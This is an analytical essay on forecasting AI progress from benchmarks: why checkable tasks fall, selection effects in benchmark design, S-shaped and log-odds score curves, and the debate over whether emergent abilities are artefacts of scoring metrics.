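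These misses aren't independent, because a forecaster who underestimates the general rate of progress will be too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. A long list of beaten forecasts may therefore contain little more information than a single one. Forecasters also weren't too low about everything, since most of them, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point.

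### Why a checkable task tends to fall

The argument that models will eventually learn to do any task with a checkable answer starts with how developers train reasoning models. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as some of its attempts succeed.

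If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. After training on that success and others like it, the model might solve the problem once in ten attempts, and some harder problems once in 100. Training on those new successes then prepares it for still harder problems. The program that checks answers during training also helps afterward, because the model can produce many answers and keep one that passes.

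Competition between developers adds to this. A well-known benchmark gives them a score to compare and advertise, so they collect similar problems for training. They can also test a new idea on it within hours and drop the idea if the score doesn't improve. Without an agreed score, they might argue for months over whether a change had helped.

Recent progress fits this account fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It warns that other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. There was also clear progress in Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. The best models struggled to win at all, but six months later the best models won over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

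However, a checking program doesn't guarantee quick progress. If a model's chance of solving a problem is one in a million, 300 attempts will almost always all fail, so training has nothing to reinforce. The model first needs easier problems that lead towards the hard one, and these may not exist. The adversarial image test has a different obstacle, because although a program can mark every answer, the attacker designs each change to fool the particular model being tested.

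The timing of progress is hard to predict even when conditions are favourable. ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025 on easily checked programming tasks, and that a time horizon of eight hours by August had seemed possible. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

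The claim that every checkable task will fall also can't be refuted unless it includes a date, because a task that models have failed at for ten years might still fall in the eleventh. Forecasters need the narrower claim that if models sometimes solve a task and developers care about it, it usually falls within a few years. The table at the start of this section supports the narrower claim.

### The selection effect

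The benchmarks in that table aren't a random sample of tasks, because their creators looked for tasks that current models failed and future ones might pass. A test can't measure progress if every model passes it or if every model will score zero on it for decades.

If benchmark designers always pick tasks that AI is about two years from managing, every benchmark will be solved in about two years. This would happen whether the harder tasks are fifty years away or impossible. A long series of solved benchmarks is therefore little evidence about tasks that nobody has yet thought worth making into a benchmark.

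Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of selection directly. Contributors tested their questions on several leading models, and the organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if the models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. This selection pushed the first scores close to zero. Some questions probably got through because the models happened to fail them despite being able to answer them, so part of the later rise in scores did not require any improvement in ability.

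Current benchmarks continue the pattern. Artificial Analysis has replaced version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, with version 4.0. Its main index uses the hardest 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark. When these tests saturate too, the list of saturated benchmarks will grow, but mainly because people keep replacing easy questions with hard ones.

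Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, connect this to the puzzle that models keep saturating new benchmarks while the economic effects of AI seem to grow more slowly. They point out that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance, and often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

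Selection can't easily explain why benchmarks fell sooner than people predicted, though it can explain why they fall. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest knew what was in MATH and how badly models did on it. Todd's panel knew that Epoch AI had designed FrontierMath to be difficult for current models. If tasks just out of reach had fallen at the expected pace, the forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. On language-model benchmarks they were mostly too low, so progress must have been faster than the forecasters expected.

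### What models still failed in late 2026

The best way to avoid the selection effect is to test models on tasks that somebody chose for another reason. Hong and colleagues picked 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and held six models to the standard they expect of employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average. In an earlier trial, in February, AI had failed all the tasks that a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over from his own work. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but nobody had chosen them for being just beyond the models' abilities.

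METR's November evaluation included tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on METR's programming and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually equalled or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

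The "none" comes from a second-hand summary and deserves some caution. Its significance also depends on how often METR's staff would call a colleague's proposal useful, since many ideas for evaluations fail, whoever proposes them. Still, the contrast with programming would be expected from the training method. A program can test a piece of code in seconds by running it, but it may take months of use to learn whether an evaluation is any good, and even then only a few specialists may be able to tell.

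These results are consistent with the claim about precisely defined tasks, because "design a useful evaluation" isn't precisely defined. But they show how much valuable work the claim doesn't cover. People can always try to make such work precise by inventing a score for it, and researchers have begun to do this.

Todd relies on several of these attempts in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) to argue that models can be worse at something and still be improving at it. One example is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research with over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and the benchmark measures how closely a model's scores match theirs. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will equal human experts in the first half of 2028. Kinniment and colleagues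 also found that models improved on tasks that are hard to score.

Agreeing with experts is a narrower skill than producing a good argument, so reaching the human level on LMCA wouldn't prove that models had acquired philosophical judgement. But it does count against the view that progress is limited to tasks that can be checked automatically. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

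Legal work is another of Todd's examples. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. The scores appear to come from different versions of the test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, Harvey's test is one of the clearest examples of a defined benchmark that was far from saturated at the end of 2026.

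Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because the comparison mixes different kinds of task and one side is extrapolated rather than measured. But a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone, and it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models with excellent benchmark scores still fall short on ordinary office work.

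In research mathematics, AI's failures have become outdated within months. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven out of ten problems in the second batch of First Proof, a series of research-level tests. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Forecasting world events falls between mathematics and tasks that depend on judgement, because the questions have definite answers but nobody can check them until the events have happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the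 first four places in the summer's individual ranking, however, so the near-tie between teams doesn't mean that the best AI system equals the best person.

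## Why do scores rise in an S-shaped curve?

Benchmark scores rarely climb in a straight line, so it is easy to make Todd's second mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points. Even if models' ability grows by the same amount every year, scores tend to rise slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

### Easy items and hard items

If item difficulty and model ability are on the same scale, and a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability, then its score is the share of items below that level. Ability is latent, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from scores.

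Suppose the average difficulty is 50 and the difficulties follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of the items between 45 and 55. If the best model starts with an ability of 35 and gains 5 points a year, its yearly scores are 0%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 100%. Ability grows steadily, but the yearly gain in the score rises from 2 points to 34 and then falls back to 2. The gains are largest in the middle because most of the items have difficulties near 50.

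If the difficulties are twice as spread out, the same seven models score 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84% and 93%. The largest yearly gain falls to 19 points.

Real models are less consistent, and sometimes fail an easy item and solve a hard one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, allows for this by giving each model a probability of solving each item. Epoch AI used a common version for mathematics problems, in which the probability is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

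σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The logistic function equals 0.02 at −4, 0.12 at −2, 0.5 at 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4. Because whether a model answers an item correctly is partly random, with a probability that follows this function, the score follows an S-curve even if all the items are equally difficult.

### The logistic curve for a whole benchmark

Many benchmarks publish only total scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore apply the same function to the benchmark as a whole:

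score = σ( α(*C* − *D*) )

*C* is the model's ability, or "capability". *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α determines how steeply the score rises with ability and is high when the items have similar difficulties.

The slope also depends on the randomness in each item. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and every item has the same *a*, then approximately

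α = 1.7 / √( (1.7/*a*)² + *s*² )

With *a* = 8 and equally difficult items, the benchmark's slope is 8. If *s* is 0.82, the slope falls to about 2. A benchmark's curve can't be steeper than its items' curves, but a wide range of difficulties can make it much shallower.

### How long does the steep part last?

Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln( score / (1 − score) ) = α(*C* − *D*)

The left side is −2.197 at a score of 10% and 2.197 at 90%. To get from one to the other, α*C* has to rise by 4.39, so ability has to rise by 4.39/α. If ability grows by *g* units a year, this takes

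years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (α*g*)

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year since 2023 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain was about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At this rate, a benchmark with a slope of 2 takes about four years to go from 10% to 90%, and one with a slope of 8 takes about one year. The table shows both benchmarks, with the same difficulty and the same models.

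| Years from the midpoint | Score, slope 2 | Score, slope 8 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10% | 0.02% |
| −1 | 25% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 37% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.98% |

Progress would look gradual to someone who followed only the first benchmark. On the second, models go from almost complete failure to almost complete success in two years, and most of the rise happens in the middle twelve months.

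Real benchmarks differ in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability scale, which it estimates from scores on many benchmarks and sets so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fitted curves for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles):

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
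|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

These slopes are smaller than 2 and 8 only because the ECI has smaller units. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, by the formula above, scores would take 3.9 years to go from 10% to 90% on WeirdML and 1.5 years on ARC-AGI.

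Individual models' scores also show the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI lists results on a practice version of the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 7%. Six months later o1 scored 73%, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. The ECI also rose unusually fast between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so part of the leap was a real gain in ability. But each ECI point also raised the score by more, about 6 percentage points compared with 1.4 between the first two models and 2 between the last two.

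### Forecasting from the flat start

Scores close to zero make it hard to predict when the steep part will begin. Suppose the best model solves 3 of a benchmark's 300 items one year and 6 the next. A logistic curve through these two scores reaches 50% after another five and a half years. But chance could easily change each count by an item or two. If the models had solved 2 and 8 items, the curve would reach 50% after another two and a half years, and if they had solved 4 and 5, it would take eighteen.

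Better data would not entirely solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a logistic curve is almost exponential at first, because whatever will eventually slow it down has little effect yet. The paper also constructs a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their final level, so even unlimited perfect measurements taken before that point couldn't show where the curve will bend.

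They found that, in practice, people who fit S-curves to unfinished trends tend to put the bend too close to the present. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a recent example. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would level off, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

Unlike a time horizon, a benchmark has a roughly known ceiling, which helps forecasters. But they still don't know how difficulty is distributed across the items. The first items that models solve are the easiest, and these may have little in common with the rest. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same problem with new technologies, whose first buyers may behave quite differently from later buyers.

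Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores are on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect the benchmarks to saturate later than they will.

### Slowing down near the top

On the benchmark with a slope of 2, the score rises by 25 points in the first year after the midpoint, 6 in the third and 2 in the fourth, even though ability grows by 0.55 units in each of these years. Steady progress should therefore produce smaller gains near the ceiling, so a slowdown there is not evidence that models have stopped improving.

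When scores level off near a benchmark's ceiling, they don't show whether models are still improving at the old rate, because scores in that range measure ability imprecisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would correspond to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would correspond to 176, give or take 4.

The second margin is probably too wide. The calculation assumes that scores scatter equally all along the curve, but the post acknowledges that they scatter less near the ends. Epoch AI's own method makes the scatter proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. Under that assumption, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

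### Log-odds

The log-odds, or logit, of a score are ln( score / (1 − score) ). If the logistic curve is right, the log-odds rise in a straight line with ability. They are −4.6 at 1%, −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. In log-odds, a rise from 98% to 99% is therefore as large as one from 50% to 67%, and a rise from 2% to 4% is slightly larger than either.

FrontierMath shows how much this can matter. On the old version, Epoch AI lists scores of 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 27% for GPT-5 (August 2025). The table compares three extrapolations of the trend between these two models with the best scores models actually reached.

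| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the scores | 36% | 52% |
| Straight line through the log-odds | 57% | 93% |
| The same, with a ceiling of 58% until the 2026 revision | 45% | 98% |
| Actual best score | 40% | 94% |

The straight line through the scores predicts best at first, but by September its prediction is 42 points too low. The third method assumes that no model could get credit for the 42% of problems in which Epoch AI later addressed errors. Under that assumption, GPT-5 was already almost halfway to the ceiling.

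This is one example, chosen with hindsight, and the 1% starting score is based on only a few solved problems. With a starting score of 2%, the second method would give 86% for September. Using log-odds would have prevented the largest error here, but that doesn't show that they make forecasts reliable.

To use them properly, one also has to correct for guessing and for faulty items. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first rescales each score:

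adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Converting adjusted scores to log-odds works badly near an uncertain ceiling. MMLU has a floor of 25% and an estimated ceiling of about 94%, so rescaling to that range turns a score of 92% into 97%, with log-odds of 3.5. If the ceiling were really 100%, the adjusted score would be 89% and the log-odds 2.1. At exactly 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, so Epoch AI replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9% in its index.

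Overestimating the ceiling can also make a forecast too high. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) assumes that ability rises linearly over time and that scores follow an S-curve as ability rises. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, but the best score in February was 80.9%. If faulty tasks keep the ceiling near 84%, no agent could have scored 87%.

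Even a perfect correction wouldn't produce a natural unit of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The logistic formula makes steps equal by assumption. "Steady progress" in the examples above means steady on that scale, and the same progress could speed up or slow down on a different one.

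### Where the logistic curve fits badly

There is stronger evidence for a flat start, a steep middle and a flat end than for the exact logistic shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%, which would result from evenly spread difficulties and no randomness. It fitted 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. The choice between them matters mainly at the ends, where forecasters most need to know the shape. With the straight line, a model can score exactly zero until shortly before the rise begins, so forecasters have no early log-odds to extrapolate.

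The shape of scores plotted against time also depends on how ability grows, which may not be even. Krakauer fitted three kinds of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks. The logistic curve fitted best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, but a straight line fitted best for MATH and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit was a lopsided S-curve that levels off at an impossible 104%. Each benchmark had only seven to ten data points, so some of these choices are close to arbitrary. For MMLU, the three curves fitted almost equally well.

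Individual models can also be far from the curve. Six models in Epoch AI's data have ECI values of about 136, all within 0.3 points of each other, yet their scores on the practice AIME range from 22% to 51%. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small programming model, scored 35% on GSM8K, while several models with a higher ECI scored around 10%. A single number for ability can't represent a model that is unusually good at one subject. Ho and colleagues also found that on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Google's Gemini models did better than the curve predicts and several Claude models did worse.

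The logistic curve also assumes that difficulties cluster around one level. If half the items were easy and the other half very hard, scores would rise to 50%, stay there until models could solve the hard items, and then rise again. Progress would seem to stall during the pause, even if ability kept growing.

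## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

S-shaped curves also appear when researchers plot scores against model size or training compute instead of time. Some of these curves stay flat at the bottom over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

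### The curves of 2022

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several factors of ten. Scores then rose sharply at the model with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

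On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing if they were trained with about 10²² operations or fewer. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations did much better.

The third curve is for Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's creators suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed training a different type of model at the same size. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

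PaLM's next smaller version had 62 billion parameters and used roughly a tenth of the compute. Because there was no model between these two sizes, the curve can't show whether the score jumped at a particular size or rose steadily.

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models didn't, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. They also report that writing out the reasoning before answering started to help LaMDA with mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 35% on the word problems of GSM8K with less than a hundredth as many parameters.

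### Linearity and breakthroughness

Many of these examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed. Its creators used two measures to separate steady improvement from sudden improvement. Let *y*₁ to *y*ₙ be the scores of a family's models, from smallest to largest. The overall improvement *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger of those two models. Then

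linearity = *I* / √( mean of (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)² )

breakthroughness = *I* / √( median of (*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *y*ᵢ)² )

If six models score 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 50%, the overall improvement is 48 points. Breakthroughness divides this by the median step, which is 1 point, and comes to 48. Linearity divides it by the root-mean-square step, which the one large step raises to about 19.7 points, and comes to 2.4. If the scores had climbed from 2% to 50% in equal steps, both measures would be 5.

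Breakthroughness depends heavily on how little the scores change before the jump. If the first five scores were 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.3% and 2.4%, breakthroughness would be 480 instead of 48, although the jump at the end would be only slightly larger. If most of the steps were exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero. A high value therefore helps to find tasks worth a closer look, but it's a poor measure of how sudden the improvement was.

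### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*²⁰. Raising accuracy per token from 90% to 95% then raises the benchmark score from 12% to 36%, and raising it to 99% raises the score to 82%.

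To connect this with model size, they assume that the loss per token (a measure of how badly the model predicts the right token) falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, with α negative

*p* = e^(−loss)

score on an answer of *L* tokens ≈ *p*^*L*

The table applies these formulas to a 20-token answer. In this example, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

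| Relative model size | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 82% | 3.6 | 2% |
| 100 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the all-or-nothing score barely moves over the first tenfold increase in model size. A small test set can hide even that slight improvement. The smallest model would get about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and appear unable to do the task at all.

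But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully account for sharp jumps. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a model about 28,000 times as large. That number is the same for answers of any length, because in these formulas a longer answer only moves the curve to the right. For accuracy to rise that much within a single tenfold increase, the loss would have to fall 22-fold, and even a rise from 1% to 30% would require it to fall almost fourfold. So the metric can explain why small models seem unable to do a task, but a steep rise also requires fast improvement on the task itself.

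Multiple-choice questions produce a different kind of step, because the model gets the point only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. A small shift in probability can therefore change the mark from 0 to 1. Across a benchmark, though, different questions would normally flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, so the average could still rise smoothly. It would rise sharply only if many questions flipped at about the same size.

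### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. They gave two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on long answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily instead. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. All-or-nothing scores also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

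This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that the original tests were too coarse to detect. It's weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because four models spread over a 500-fold range of sizes leave large gaps. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 4,237, 9,237 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000.

For the second test, they re-analysed BIG-bench. Using breakthroughness, they found possible emergent abilities under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the standard multiple-choice score. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use these two metrics, because if nearly all did, nearly all the jumps would appear there whatever the cause. They made a more direct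 comparison using the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. Tasks with a jump in the multiple-choice score showed no jump under the Brier score, which also accounts for how much probability the model gives each option.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a model classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often that had happened with language models.

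"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI's news story about the research included a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the paper's evidence from two arithmetic tasks and a re-analysis of BIG-bench.

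### Thresholds that survive a smooth metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found cases in which abilities still appeared suddenly after the metric was changed. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token during the main phase of its training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

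On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This is a smooth metric, but it showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which seems to support the mirage explanation. For one question it is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets

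(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Suppose a model answers a four-option question by putting 70% on an option at random and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it then learns to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, although its guesses are still no better than chance. Du and colleagues found that before the threshold their models did no better than 0.75. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show only that a model has become less confident in its guesses, which is a reason for caution about the LaMDA result too.

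In Du and colleagues' results, however, performance starts to improve at the threshold and then rises gradually. Their four datasets are two pairs of similar tests, so the shared threshold is less striking than it would be for four unrelated tasks. The loss threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

They suggest that the four datasets have thresholds because they are harder than the rest. The multiple-choice format alone can't be the reason, since scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

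*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes another case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. There was one sharp transition as the models grew and another as the share of biographies increased. Both were visible in the loss on new text, which gives partial credit for every token. Together with Du's results, this makes it unlikely that scoring rules explain every threshold.

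### When only a perfect answer counts

Even when a smooth metric removes a jump, people may still care most about the all-or-nothing score. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't arrive. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair that breaks another part of the program scores zero, and a programmer would agree with that score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the useful metric for practical and policy decisions may be inherently discontinuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about both whether the metric is smooth and what a score shows about mastery of a task.

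Someone worried about a dangerous ability cares about when a model can carry out the whole task. If one model gets 90% of the steps right and the next gets 99%, the improvement on each step may be gradual, but a 20-step plan goes from usually failing to usually working.

A defender of the mirage explanation could argue that a smooth metric gives advance warning, which is true if forecasters know how it translates into the useful metric. In the 20-token example, they know this only because the example assumes that errors are independent. Suppose two models each get 95% of tokens right. The first makes its errors independently and gets 36% of answers entirely right. The second gets every token right on three quarters of the questions and 80% of tokens right on each of the rest, so it gets 75% of answers entirely right. Someone who knew only the accuracy per token couldn't tell the models apart.

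Small errors in forecasting accuracy per token also grow with the length of the answer. If a forecaster predicts 98% accuracy per token and the model reaches 99%, the forecast is off by only one percentage point. But if an answer has 200 tokens and every token must be correct, the forecaster would expect a score of 2% and the model would score 13%.

After a jump, researchers can try several metrics until they find one that rises smoothly, but beforehand they have to pick one without knowing whether its slow improvement will ever lead to success on the task. Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they noted that this didn't let them predict the size at which the scores would rise.

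### Predicting scores from smaller models

Forecasts are easier once models have begun to score above chance. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI studied eleven kinds of language model whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. When Owen used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute, the typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. An average is easier to predict partly because tasks that improve earlier than expected offset others that improve later.

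An error of 18 points can be the difference between a model that is barely useful at a task and one that is fairly reliable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the cause of such errors in multiple-choice tests. For five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the result on each question correlated with training compute.

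Researchers first measured the probability that a model gives to the right answer among everything it could have written next. On a science test called ARC Challenge, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the options listed in the question and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong marks reduced the share further.

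Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the whole remaining 60%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option, which varies much more from model to model than the probability of the right answer.

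Switching to the Brier score didn't solve the problem, because that score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. A metric can therefore change smoothly and still be hard to predict, which qualifies the advice in the 2023 mirage paper, by the same first author, that smooth metrics are probably better for forecasting. However, the study measured correlations for single questions and didn't test forecasts of whole benchmarks. Owen's smaller error for averages shows that an average can be fairly predictable even when the scores that make it up are not.

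Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported simple trends in task scores. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, so that a forecaster could extend the line to larger models. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, had no trend, or improved suddenly.

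Breakthroughs were only one of the five groups that make up the 61%, so that figure is not the share of abilities that are emergent. A task may also lack a trend because all the models are too weak or too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but a group with a wider range of losses did. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

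*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the research so far similarly. Accuracy often follows a simple function of training compute in controlled comparisons, but this pattern frequently breaks down among models that different developers trained in different ways.

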